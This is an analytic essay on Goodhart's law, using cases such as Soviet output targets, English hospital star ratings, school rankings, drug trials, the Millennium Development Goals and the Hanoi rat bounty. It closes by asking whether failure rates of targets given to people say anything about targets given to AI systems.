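An output distortion occurs when people meet a target at the expense of something important that it doesn't measure. The famous example is a story about a nail factory that made only tiny nails when planners counted them and only huge ones when planners weighed them. *Tomorrow Is Three Suits*, a 1960s *Time* article, described this as a general tendency. Contributors to Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, could not confirm that the factory existed, but they traced the giant nail to a cartoon in the Soviet magazine *Krokodil* and a less extreme version to a 1957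 *Newsweek* report. One of them found a better-documented case, a chemical-equipment factory that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its plan measured output by weight.

Managers also added fictional goods, which Russians called *pripiski*, to their reports. This often required collusion, because if a factory received fewer parts than its supplier had reported, its managers would notice at once. The most notorious fraud began after the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief of Riazan province, promised enormous increases in meat deliveries. Officials then counted the same meat more than once as it circulated between provinces, and they reported future deliveries as already made. Farms also slaughtered large numbers of animals, including horses. The fraud became a public scandal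 in 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

Loyal managers would have had no reason to report meat that didn't exist or hide a factory's capacity. The Soviet Union may at times have come close to having such managers. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Joseph Berliner's view that there were "heroic periods" when many people gave planners honest information, though he thought such periods were exceptional. In the case of the heavy chemical equipment, a loyal director would have switched to the better model if free to choose, but not under orders to maximize tonnage. The slaughter in Riazan could also have continued without fraud, because killing breeding animals raises this year's deliveries and the campaign's target did not count the herds needed for later years.

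Rule-breaking was poor evidence of disloyalty. Harrison explains that both honest and dishonest managers had to break rules to fulfil the plan, and that their superiors often could not tell the two apart. The superiors also had reason not to look closely, because their own reputations depended on the same reports.

### Star ratings in the English health service

Under a system that Bevan and Hood called "targets and terror", the British government gave each public health organisation in England a yearly rating of up to three stars from 2001, based on about 50 kinds of targets. It published the ratings, and managers who did badly on the targets were at greater risk of being dismissed.

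Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By April to June 2004, only 5.3% did, even though more people were attending. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After the target began to count towards their star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

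Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so England can be compared with them. In March 2003 almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. The share waiting that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The ratings changed what hospitals reported, and later studies found that the ratings also shortened real waits.

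In 2004/05, hospitals reported seeing 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were seen in that time. This gap does not prove that anyone falsified records. Patients may misjudge a long wait, and auditors found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded time, including some computer systems more than ten years old. The survey figure had also risen from 69% two years earlier, which suggests that waits did get shorter.

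The ambulance records are harder to explain without dishonesty. If crews record their times honestly, the number of responses should decline unevenly with time, with no spike at the eight-minute limit. Instead, some services had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them below the limit.

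Staff in other parts of the system also found ways to meet their targets:

- Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. The clock did not start until the patients came in, and the waiting ambulances could not answer other calls.
- Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when inspectors measured emergency waits.
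- One target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for patients admitted in an emergency. Some staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- Nine hospital organisations inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, which affected nearly 6,000 patient records.

Loyal staff would not have altered the ambulance times or renamed the trolleys, because neither helped patients. They probably would not have kept patients in ambulances either. The cancelled operations are less clear, since a conscientious manager might believe that ministers had deliberately put emergency patients first. Some waiting-list errors came from junior staff following established but incorrect procedures, and more loyalty would not have prevented those.

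Other problems came from the category definitions. The share of emergency calls classified as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50% across ambulance services. In some places the rules put less serious cases in the top category and gave urgent patients lower priority, so a crew that followed the rules faithfully would still have reached the less urgent patient first.

There were also strong allegations that some ambulance services moved depots from the countryside into towns. A selfish manager might do this to earn a star, but a loyal one might do it to reach as many people as possible within eight minutes. The move might even save lives overall. Whether it was a failure depends on how much longer it is acceptable for people in the countryside to wait so that people in towns get help faster, and the target did not specify this.

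### Four types of provider

Bevan and Hood sort the people and organisations that provide public services by motive:

- **Saints** may disagree with some of the government's goals, but their commitment to public service is strong enough that they report their own failures. One London hospital organisation twice drew attention to bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself.
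- **Honest triers** broadly share the government's goals. They do not advertise their failures, but they don't manipulate data to hide them. A children's heart surgery unit in Bristol had very high death rates in the 1990s and made no attempt to conceal the evidence.
- **Reactive gamers** also broadly share the goals, but game the targets when they have a reason and an opportunity. When general practitioners had to see patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies reportedly refused to book appointments further ahead than that.
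- **Rational maniacs** do not share the goals and manipulate data to conceal what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered at least 215 of his patients and appeared able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

Bevan and Hood expect gaming only from reactive gamers and rational maniacs. Saints disclose bad results and honest triers leave the data alone, so a government that employed only these two types could trust the figures it received, apart from measurement errors. But honest providers may start to game the targets if they see gaming rewarded and honesty punished. Bevan and Hood thought the star ratings had increased the share of reactive gamers.

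They could not estimate how many providers belonged to each type, because nobody systematically audited the data. They suggest the cynical explanation that the government also wanted good numbers and had little reason to look for problems. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target.

Reactive gamers want patients to recover, as the government does, but they also want to keep their jobs. Because they already care about health, teaching them to care more might change little. The loyalty test therefore has to remove their private stake in the number.

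The claim that only two types game targets holds well for falsified records, but less well for output distortions, which Bevan and Hood also count as gaming. An honest trier who believes the targets express the government's real priorities may neglect whatever they omit in good faith. Bevan and Hood partly recognize this when they say that letting a part stand for the whole would be a significant problem even without gaming.

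### The eyesight losses in Bristol

The most serious harm Bevan and Hood describe happened at Bristol Eye Hospital. The hospital had a target for how long new patients waited for a first appointment, but none for follow-ups, so it cancelled and delayed follow-ups to meet the target. Staff recorded clinical incidents for all patients, and these records showed that 25 people lost vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood thought this was probably an underestimate. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reports that some of the 25 went blind and others lost part of their sight.

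The case became famous partly because it was exaggerated. Tony Wright, who chaired the parliamentary committee that investigated it, complained in a debate (Hansard, 2004) that press reports had raised the number from tens to hundreds and then to thousands. The original evidence came from an eye surgeon, whom the trade magazine HSJ describes as the hospital's own witness. In Bevan and Hood's terms, the surgeon acted as a "saint" by reporting the harm, but the managers who cancelled the appointments may have had different motives.

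Unlike the corrected ambulance times, the hospital's figures could have been accurate, because new patients really did get earlier appointments. The harm came from taking those appointments from people with chronic diseases such as glaucoma, which can cause permanent sight loss if doctors do not monitor it.

Managers with the same information and freedom but no fear of dismissal might well have protected the follow-ups, so to that extent the failure depended on self-interest. But a target that included waits for follow-ups, with enough weight on patients at risk of blindness, would also have given selfish managers a reason to protect them. And loyal managers under strict instructions to minimize waits for first appointments could have cancelled the same follow-ups. The eyesight losses therefore resulted partly from an incomplete target, and loyalty would have prevented them only if managers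 had been free to depart from that target.

The omission lasted much longer than the star ratings. HSIB's *Lack of timely monitoring of patients with glaucoma* (2020), a report by England's health safety investigators, cites research suggesting that delayed follow-ups cause severe or permanent sight loss in about 22 patients a month. The investigators also found that few hospitals were submitting data on follow-up delays, according to the fuller account published by their successor body, HSSIB. In July 2025 an MP told the House of Commons that waiting-list data still covered only first appointments (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

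These later losses are weak evidence of what happens without pressure on managers, because the systems that replaced star ratings still emphasized targets. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists attributes the delays mainly to another cause, a lack of capacity in hospital eye services. When a clinic has too few appointments, some patients will wait too long however loyal its managers are. Counting follow-ups would not create more appointments, but it would help managers give the existing ones to the patients most likely to go blind without them.

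## Which institutional failures happened without anyone gaming?

It is hard to tell how much of the harm at Bristol Eye Hospital came from managers' fears for their jobs. The loyalty test gives a clearer result when a measure failed although nobody manipulated it. Some of the best examples come from medical trials, because a patient's heart does not respond to incentives. Others come from schools and laboratories, where people do have a stake in the results, but chance or copying can mislead everyone even when nobody games the measure.

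### Small schools at both ends of the ranking

From 1997, North Carolina gave a banner and a banquet to teachers at the 25 schools whose pupils' test scores had grown most since the previous spring. The state also sent assistance teams to the schools with the poorest results. Kane and Staiger studied 840 of the state's elementary schools in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* (2002) and found that small schools were overrepresented in both groups. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest tenth of schools made the top 25 at least once, 23 times the rate for the largest tenth. All but one of the schools that received an assistance team were in the smallest four-tenths.

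Small schools were no better or worse on average, but their results were noisier, because a few gifted or disruptive pupils can move the average of a small group. If individual results have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n pupils has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose σ is 10 points and the state rewards any school that finishes 3 points above normal. A typical school that tests 25 pupils will do this by luck about once in 15 years, while an equally good school that tests 100 will do it about once in 740.

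Kane and Staiger also estimated how much of the yearly change in schools' scores was luck. The correlation between one year's change and the next would be −0.5 if scores were pure noise, because a lucky year would produce a rise followed by a fall, and 0 if every change were permanent. For fourth-grade mathematics in North Carolina it was −0.37, which implies that about 74% of the variation in yearly changes was temporary.

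These rankings would have been the same with perfectly loyal teachers, but averaging several years of scores would have made them more reliable. Like the lucky class in the tutoring service, the small schools are a borderline Goodhart failure, because their scores were unreliable before anyone offered a banner. The rankings do harm when people act on them. In 1999 Provincetown had the largest improvement in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* described how the town had changed its teaching. Only 22 pupils had taken the test, so the improvement may have been due to luck rather than to anything another school could copy.

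A well-meant rule can make noise more harmful. To win an award in California, a school had to improve overall and within each sizeable ethnic or low-income group. The rule protected minority pupils from neglect, but it gave diverse schools more chances to fail. If each group has an independent 80% chance of passing, a school with four groups has only a 41% chance. Among the smallest fifth of California's elementary schools, diverse schools were almost half as likely to win as homogeneous ones, even though their scores had grown slightly more. An objective list that required a minimum of every good would have the same problem if its measures were noisy.

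Some inflated scores seem to have come from familiarity with the test rather than luck. Kane and Staiger cite a New Jersey test on which 86% of pupils passed when adding decimals laid out vertically, but only 46% passed when the decimals were laid out horizontally. In Kentucky, more than half of teachers said familiarity with the state's test had been important in raising scores, while only 16% credited broad improvements in knowledge and skills. Gaming may explain only some of this. Teachers had reason to want higher scores, but some may have been as sincere as the tutors who taught from past papers.

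### Honest laboratories and false discoveries

Selection can do more lasting damage when it acts on methods that people pass on. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that compete to publish papers. The scientists in the model "never cheat", and they don't adjust their methods to get ahead.

One in ten of the hypotheses they test is true. Each lab has a power, W, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and an effort level, e, between 1 and 100. Effort prevents false positives but slows the lab down:

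chance of starting a study in each period = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

chance that a false hypothesis tests positive = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

The labs begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Journals in the model publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Over 100 periods, the formulas give these averages for a careful lab and a careless one:

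| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62 | 100 |
| True discoveries published | 5 | 8 |
| False discoveries published | 3 | 60 |

The careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers. It also makes more true discoveries because it works faster, but 88% of its papers are wrong, compared with 36% for the careful lab.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated a population of labs for a million periods. In each period, one of the older labs closes. The model then draws ten labs at random, and the one with the most credit for its publications founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with small random changes. When the researchers held statistical power constant and let effort vary, effort fell and false discoveries increased. No lab decided to be careless. Labs that happened to put in slightly less effort published more, so more new labs inherited their methods.

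Replication, in which labs repeat published studies to check them, slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit it would earn for a new finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort eventually fell to the minimum. Some careless labs went unchecked, and those labs had the longest publication lists.

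The model shows that bad methods can spread through an honest profession, but the evidence that they have done so is weaker. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this had not improved despite decades of advice to use larger samples. However, the reviews show that power stayed low, not that it fell. Power would also have stayed low if scientists had knowingly run small, quick studies to advance their careers. Smaldino and McElreath think that honest error and strategy probably both played a part, and they acknowledge that the data cannot show how much each contributed.

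A follow-up modeling paper, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), states that the process requires a bottleneck in hiring and promotion, and that getting through it must depend on numbers that can diverge from the quality of research. Wanting to find the truth would not be enough to stop the process, because the labs in the first model already wanted to. They would also have had to know which of their methods were bad.

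### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

A measure can also fail without competition if people are wrong about what improving it will do. After a heart attack, many patients have extra, early heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this kept patients alive.

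The doctors first looked for a drug that improved each patient's heartbeat. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), they found one for 1,727 of 2,309 patients, and only those patients entered the main comparison. They were then randomly assigned to continue the drug or take a placebo. As measured by heartbeat, the treatment had therefore already succeeded in everyone the researchers compared.

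After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients (7.7%) taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 (3.0%) taking a matching placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial.

Gaming cannot explain this result, because patients cannot deliberately suppress extra heartbeats to do well on a test. Random assignment also means that the patients on the drugs were not sicker to begin with, except by chance. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove that danger, and the drugs apparently added another, though the trial did not establish how. This is a simple kind of misspecification, in which doctors treated a predictor of death as if it were a cause. They could correct the error by counting deaths directly, but friendship and knowledge are harder to count reliably.

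Drug companies' self-interest may have helped make the drugs popular before the trial. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the companies' financial interests caused massive bias in this episode. If he is right, self-interest helped persuade doctors to trust the measure. But it did not make the drugs lethal, and an honest company that believed in the measure could have sold the same drugs.

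Suppressing extra beats was a bad target for the patients in CAST, but it may not be a bad target for everyone. The trial enrolled people between six days and two years after a heart attack, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors later applied CAST's findings to many heart conditions that the trial did not cover.

### Oregon's first list of treatments

Around 1990 Oregon tried to decide openly which treatments its Medicaid programme, the public insurance for people on low incomes, should pay for. It appointed a commission of five physicians, four members of the public, a nurse and a social worker. According to The American Prospect's *Unhealthy Rations* (1991), the commission would rank more than 2,000 types of treatment by cost and benefit, an actuary would work out what each one cost, and the state would pay for them in ranked order until the budget ran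 out.

The first computer-generated list ranked tooth caps so far above surgery for acute appendicitis that the state might have covered the caps but not the surgery.

The list followed a standard economic method, which David Hadorn explains in a chapter on the Oregon exercise. The method divides the cost of each service by its expected health benefit. In an invented example, a tooth cap costs $40 and adds the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years, while an appendix operation costs $6,000 and adds 45. The cap ranks higher because it costs $100 per healthy year, while the operation costs $133. This ranking is correct if the goal is to get the most healthy years from a fixed budget, since the price of one operation would buy 150 caps, which would add 60 healthy years in total.

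Most people would still operate on the patient with appendicitis. One explanation is that the estimates of cost and benefit were poor, in which case better data would have improved the list. Another is that people care more about rescuing someone from death than about any sum of small benefits. The formula left that concern out, so better data would not have corrected for it.

The commissioners revised the list using their own judgment and public opinion, and cost no longer directly determined a treatment's rank. The new version had 709 entries, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Treatment for bacterial pneumonia came first, and treatment for babies born with little or no brain came last.

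The dispute about weights continued. In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve the plan, mainly because it would have discriminated against disabled people, as the US health department's *Rejection of Oregon's Comprehensive Waiver* (1992) records. Opponents objected to what the ranking would do if officials followed it faithfully, so they did not need to accuse anyone of gaming.

Oregon's first list is good evidence that a reasonable formula can produce a ranking that its own designers reject. The state never used the list, so it is not evidence of harm. The commissioners could see that it was wrong to rank tooth caps above appendicitis, and they had the authority to change the list. They could have missed a smaller error, between two treatments that few people have opinions about.

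### The Millennium Development Goals

The Millennium Development Goals are probably the closest that governments have come to pursuing an objective list. World leaders adopted the Millennium Declaration at the United Nations in 2000, and in 2001 UN officials turned parts of it into eight goals, including less hunger, primary schooling for all and fewer deaths among children and mothers. Most of the goals had numerical targets for 2015.

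Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein (2013), in *The Power of Numbers*, brought together 11 studies of how the goals affected development policy. They explain that the UN first introduced the numbers to make countries' progress reports consistent. By 2005 the UN was treating them as targets and encouraging governments to change their national plans to reach them.

With few exceptions, officials kept only the Declaration's targets for which they had agreed indicators and robust data. This removed much of the Declaration, including commitments on democracy, free media, minority rights and violence against women. An objective list that includes autonomy could lose it for the same reason, since autonomy is harder to measure than school enrolment.

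The goals that survived became narrower:

- Governments had earlier agreed to pursue better teaching, adult literacy and secondary schooling. The education goal covered the completion of primary school.
- The goal on women's equality sidelined all but one of the 13 points that governments had agreed at a UN conference in Beijing in 1995.
- The hunger target relied on calorie consumption and children's weight for their age, which can miss families whose food supply is insecure.
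- One of the three indicators for child mortality was vaccination against measles, which caused only about 4% of deaths among children under five.

None of these omissions required a government to falsify anything. Even if every official had been honest and had worked only to reach the targets, adult literacy would not have counted toward them. Officials with more freedom could have continued to support it, so the harm depended partly on how literally officials took the list.

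Whether the list actually moved money away from other goods is harder to establish. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues calculated how wealthy donor countries divided the aid that they committed to particular sectors:

| Share of sector aid | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | 2007–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| Education | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Water and sanitation | 10% | 7% | 7% |
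| Agriculture | 7% | 5% | 5% |

These figures only partly fit the idea of diversion. Water and hunger were both on the list, yet water and agriculture lost share. Because total aid was growing, yearly aid for agriculture still rose from about $2.8 billion to $4.6 billion. HIV gained the most, but activists had begun raising money for it before the goals existed, and one of the 11 studies concluded that the HIV movement had shaped the goals more than it was shaped by them. We also cannot observe how donors would have divided aid without the goals.

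Fukuda-Parr and colleagues do not regard the goals as a failure overall. They accept that the goals drew attention to poverty and helped raise support for reducing it. They judge the omissions by the standards of human rights and human development, so a critic who thinks food and vaccines should come first might find some of them reasonable.

Some governments and schools did game related numbers. One aid programme paid countries according to the vaccination rates they reported, and researchers at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, found that this led 41 African countries to overstate coverage of a common childhood vaccine by about 5%. In Kenya, official figures diverged from household surveys after the government replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil, which gave schools a reason to report more pupils. The center reported that the surveys showed no rise in enrolment.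 Honest reporting would have corrected both numbers, but the goals would still have left out adult literacy, and the enrolment figures would still not have measured whether pupils were learning.

Interests also influenced the list. The head of the UN's AIDS agency made sure that HIV was on it. The hunger target changed from halving the number of hungry people to halving their proportion, which is easier when the population is growing. If a population grows by a third, halving the proportion reduces the number of hungry people by only a third. The Millennium Development Goals are a mixed case. This was not gaming in the usual sense, because nobody was manipulating a measure after the target was set, but honest officials could do harm by following a list that other people had bargained over.

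### Pushing blood sugar towards normal

CAST's target was wrong from the first dose, but in another large trial the measure seemed trustworthy until doctors pushed it further than usual. People with type 2 diabetes have too much sugar in their blood, and doctors track it with a test called HbA1c, which reflects the average level over the previous two or three months. Earlier studies had found that each additional percentage point of HbA1c went with a 12 to 14% higher risk of death, so it was natural to expect that bringing patients close to a normal level would save lives.

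The ACCORD trial (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008, *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*) tested this in 10,251 patients who had heart disease or a high risk of it. Their median HbA1c was 8.1% at the start. Doctors aimed for less than 6% in a randomly chosen half of the patients and for 7 to 7.9% in the rest. Within a year the medians were 6.4% and 7.5%, so the intensive treatment had improved the measure, although it missed its target.

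After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The risk of death was 22% higher in the intensive group, which amounted to about one extra death for every 95 patients treated. The researchers ended the intensive treatment 17 months early.

As in CAST, gaming could not have produced this result. The committee that judged the causes of death did not know which treatment each patient had received. ACCORD also comes close to directly testing lower pressure, since the standard group received similar drugs with a less ambitious target. Fewer patients in that group died.

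This case may differ from the tutoring service's ten hours of drill, despite the resemblance. Within the intensive group, patients with higher blood sugar were more likely to die, with the risk rising steadily as average HbA1c went from 6 to 9%. Intensive treatment seemed more dangerous than standard treatment only for patients whose average stayed above 7%. The harm may therefore have come from trying hard to lower blood sugar in patients who did not respond, rather than from low blood sugar itself. Gerstein and colleagues could not identify the cause, but they mention the speed of the reduction and interactions between drugs among many possibilities. The intensive group also had three times as many episodes of dangerously low blood sugar that needed medical help.

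In the tutoring example, hours of drill and test scores rose together, so it made no practical difference whether we blamed extreme effort or extreme scores. In ACCORD, extreme effort and extreme values of the measure did not go together, so the distinction matters. The trial is fairly good evidence that pushing harder to improve a useful measure can do harm. It is weaker evidence of extremal divergence in the strict sense, which means that the measure itself stopped tracking health at low values.

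Observational studies do not resolve this. *J-curve relationship between long term glycemic control and mortality in diabetic patients* studied people with diabetes who had a procedure to open their arteries after a heart attack. It found the fewest deaths at an HbA1c of 6.5 to 7% and about twice the risk of death below that range. But *HbA1c Measured in Stored Erythrocytes Is Positively Linearly Associated with Mortality* followed 4,345 people with diabetes and found that lower HbA1c was associated with lower mortality throughout the range. Neither study assigned patients a blood-sugar level, so other differences between them could explain both patterns.

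The extra deaths are somewhat disputed. The uncertainty range for the 22% increase was 1 to 46%, so the result only just excluded no effect. In other large trials of strict control, intensive treatment did not significantly raise deaths, and *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality* notes that newly diagnosed patients in a British trial eventually benefited from it. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) found that, about nine years after ACCORD began, total deaths in the two groups no longer differed significantly, but deaths from heart and circulatory disease were still 20% more likely in the intensive group. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* (2023), a reanalysis that adjusted for patients changing treatment, concluded that intensive treatment had prevented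 deaths. The safest reading is that the lower target did not produce the longer lives that earlier studies had led doctors to expect.

### Rows of spruce

German forestry has become a standard example of optimizing a single number, and it also involved something that cannot game a measure: trees. The political scientist James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how foresters in Prussia and Saxony began managing woodland for a steady supply of timber in the late eighteenth century. They replaced mixed woods with rows of trees of the same age and species, often Norway spruce, which were easy to count and harvest.

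The first planting grew well, and foresters elsewhere copied the method. In Scott's account, later plantings often did worse. The first trees had lived off soil the old forest had built up, and storms and insects do more damage where all the trees are alike. Spruces take most of a century to mature, so the foresters who chose them did not live to see the problem. More loyal foresters with the same knowledge would have planted the same rows.

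Scott's forestry case combines two mechanisms. The first is misspecification, because the timber figures left out soil, wildlife and the villagers who had gathered food and firewood in the old woods. Some of the harm to them began when foresters felled the first mixed wood. The second is closer to extremal divergence, because timber itself declined only after foresters had simplified the forest so much that it could no longer maintain its soil.

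Forest historians point out that felling, grazing and the gathering of fallen leaves had already exhausted many of the woods that the foresters replaced, and that spruce was one of the few valuable trees that would grow on such poor ground. This earlier damage could account for some of the later decline, but no one ran a randomized comparison with similar mixed woods to find out how much. German foresters also recognized the dangers of planting a single species long before Scott did. Karl Gayer, a professor of forestry in Munich, was campaigning for mixed forests by the 1880s.

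## How far can the institutional record be trusted as evidence?

Targets that fail usually give people more to write about than targets that work, so anyone who collects published cases will find mostly failures, whatever the true rate. Suppose governments set 1,000 targets and 100 of them fail badly. If people publish articles about half of the bad failures but only 2% of the other targets, the literature will contain 50 bad failures and 18 other cases. Almost three-quarters of the published cases will be bad failures, compared with 10% of all the targets.

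Failures can also go unrecorded, because successful gaming is hard to see. Jacob and Levitt's method missed more than 40% of the cheating they had simulated, and nobody systematically audited the data behind England's star ratings. We therefore can't tell from a list of failures how often targets fail. The list can show that a kind of failure is possible, and a well-documented case can show how it happened.

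### Cobras and rats

The best-known case, the cobra bounty in colonial Delhi, may never have happened. In the usual telling, British officials offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. When the officials cancelled the bounty, the breeders released their snakes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this story only supposedly historical, but John and colleagues include it in their table of examples, citing a 2001 book by the economist Horst Siebert.

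A similar story about rats has much better support. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi, who feared bubonic plague, began paying rat catchers for each dead rat. Deliveries grew rapidly, but the number of rats underground did not seem to fall. As the corpses piled up, the officials switched to tails and offered the public one cent for each. People soon noticed live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, people released the now-worthless rats. The historian Michael Vann described the episode in a 2003 journal article. Vann and Clarke's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, a later history in comic form, reprints 49 primary sources.

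Vann expected about ten colleagues to read his article, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. A decade later, the Freakonomics podcast invited him on because the story was relevant to economics. If he had found that the bounty reduced the number of rats, probably few people beyond those colleagues would have read the article.

Both stories are about gaming. A Hanoi resident who cared only about preventing plague would not have bred rats. Clever cheating makes a better story than noisy test scores at small schools, so the famous cases probably exaggerate both how often targets fail and how many of those failures come from gaming.

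### Targets that did more good than harm

Studies that follow a target whether or not it fails give a fairer picture. England's limits on waits for planned hospital treatment make a good test because Scotland did not adopt the same policy. Between 2001 and 2005 the English limit fell in steps from 18 months to 6, and managers who missed it could lose their jobs. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits to cancel out anything that affected both countries equally.

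By this measure, the policy shortened the average English wait by 13 days and the 90th-percentile wait, which only one patient in ten exceeded, by 55 days. Part of the gap opened because waits grew in Scotland, so the estimate depends on the assumption that they would have grown in England too without the policy. Trends in Wales and Northern Ireland resembled Scotland's, which makes the assumption more plausible.

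Propper and colleagues also looked for harm elsewhere. English hospitals admitted 11% more patients for planned care, and the researchers found no sign that they treated fewer emergencies or sent people home sooner. Deaths within 30 days of admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, a large change when the average was about 16%.

Propper and colleagues found that hospitals manipulated their waiting lists. For every extra percentage point of patients who would exceed the waiting-time limit unless treated that quarter, a hospital suspended about 2% more patients from its list and removed about 2.5% more. Some of these changes may have come from keeping the lists more accurately. The researchers found no resulting harm to health, but they measured only patients whom hospitals had treated, and some of the people removed from the lists may never have received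 treatment.

The evidence on England's four-hour target for emergency departments is less consistent. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) studied all 155 hospital organisations and found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. They found no evidence that hospitals neglected unmeasured work or made waits look shorter than they were. These findings are hard to reconcile with Bevan and Hood's reports of cancelled operations and patients kept in ambulances, unless those practices were too local or too brief to appear in the national data.

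Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, did find distortions when they examined individual patients' records from 2011 to 2013. A visit was 2.5 times as likely to end in the ten minutes before the four-hour limit as in any other ten-minute window, according to NBER's *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. Gruber and colleagues estimated the smooth distribution that waits would have followed without this spike, then compared patients' actual treatment and survival with what that distribution implied.

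Gruber and colleagues found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes, which they revised to 21 in the version published in 2023. It also led doctors to admit more patients, by 4.6 percentage points. Most of these patients seem to have received little extra treatment, so the admissions were largely a way to end the recorded wait, and they helped raise costs by about 5%. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients, though the reduction had shrunk to 3% after a year.

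Faster treatment probably explains the lower death rate. Deaths fell most among patients with the most severe conditions. Their waits had shortened most, but their chance of admission had risen no more than other patients'. The estimate assumes that doctors didn't choose whom to hurry based on who was likely to survive. Patients' ages and whether they came by ambulance showed no sign of such a choice, although doctors hurried women slightly more often than men.

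In this case, a target distorted medical decisions and still saved lives. A target can produce a good average result even when particular hospitals game it. New Zealand set a six-hour limit, and researchers found widespread gaming in at least four health districts. Staff there discharged patients to short-stay units that existed only in name, or stopped the clock.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, ran a randomized trial of teacher bonuses in 300 government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of the schools could earn bonuses for their pupils' gains in mathematics and language. The bonuses averaged about 3% of a year's salary. After two years, pupils in those schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the other 100 schools.

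Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in two subjects that earned no bonus, by 0.11 standard deviations in science and 0.18 in social studies, although the multitask model gives reason to worry that teachers would neglect whatever earned no bonus. They improved on questions that had not appeared in earlier tests, and on questions that presented a familiar idea in an unfamiliar way. The researchers found two cases of cheating in the second year and excluded them.

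Muralidharan and Sundararaman had designed the scheme to prevent the usual problems. It rewarded progress by pupils at every level, so teachers had no reason to concentrate on those near a pass mark. A pupil who missed the final test counted as a loss, which discouraged teachers from keeping weak pupils away. Outsiders supervised the tests.

The schools also had a lot of room for improvement. An earlier national study had found that, on any given day, a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent and fewer than half were teaching. When teachers do so little on a fixed wage, a bonus can help pupils even if it shifts effort towards tested skills, as in the earlier example of a teacher with 10 hours to divide.

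Other trials were less encouraging. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite one in Kenya where test scores rose but pupils lost the gains after the bonuses ended, and two in the United States that found no effect on learning.

Gerrish's *The Impact of Performance Management on Performance in Public Organizations* (2016) combined 2,188 estimates from 49 studies and found that performance management had a small effect on average. The effect was substantially larger in high-quality studies that included signs of good management practice. We might expect the benefits to fade if workers steadily learned to game their targets, but Gerrish's 2014 conference paper on the same estimates reported mixed evidence about the effect of time. George and van der Wal's *Does Performance-Related-Pay work?* also found a small positive effect of performance pay in the public sector.

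These averages can mislead because researchers who judge a target by the targeted number will count successful gaming as improvement. The studies from England and India are more convincing because the researchers also checked unrewarded outcomes, such as deaths and science scores. Together, these studies rule out the strong reading of Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that any measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

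### Extrapolating by mechanism

Even an unbiased count of failed targets would be weak evidence about AI. If 30% of hospital targets failed, it would not follow that a welfare score given to an AI system had a 30% chance of failing. All the hospitals employed people, and if the failures depended on something about people, a larger sample of hospitals would only give a more precise failure rate for targets given to people.

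Toxicologists have the same problem when they test chemicals on animals. A chemical that causes cancer in rats might not cause it in humans, and testing more rats won't settle the question. The reasoning also seems circular, because to know that rats are a good guide to humans, we would have to know how the chemical acts in humans, and then we wouldn't need the rat tests.

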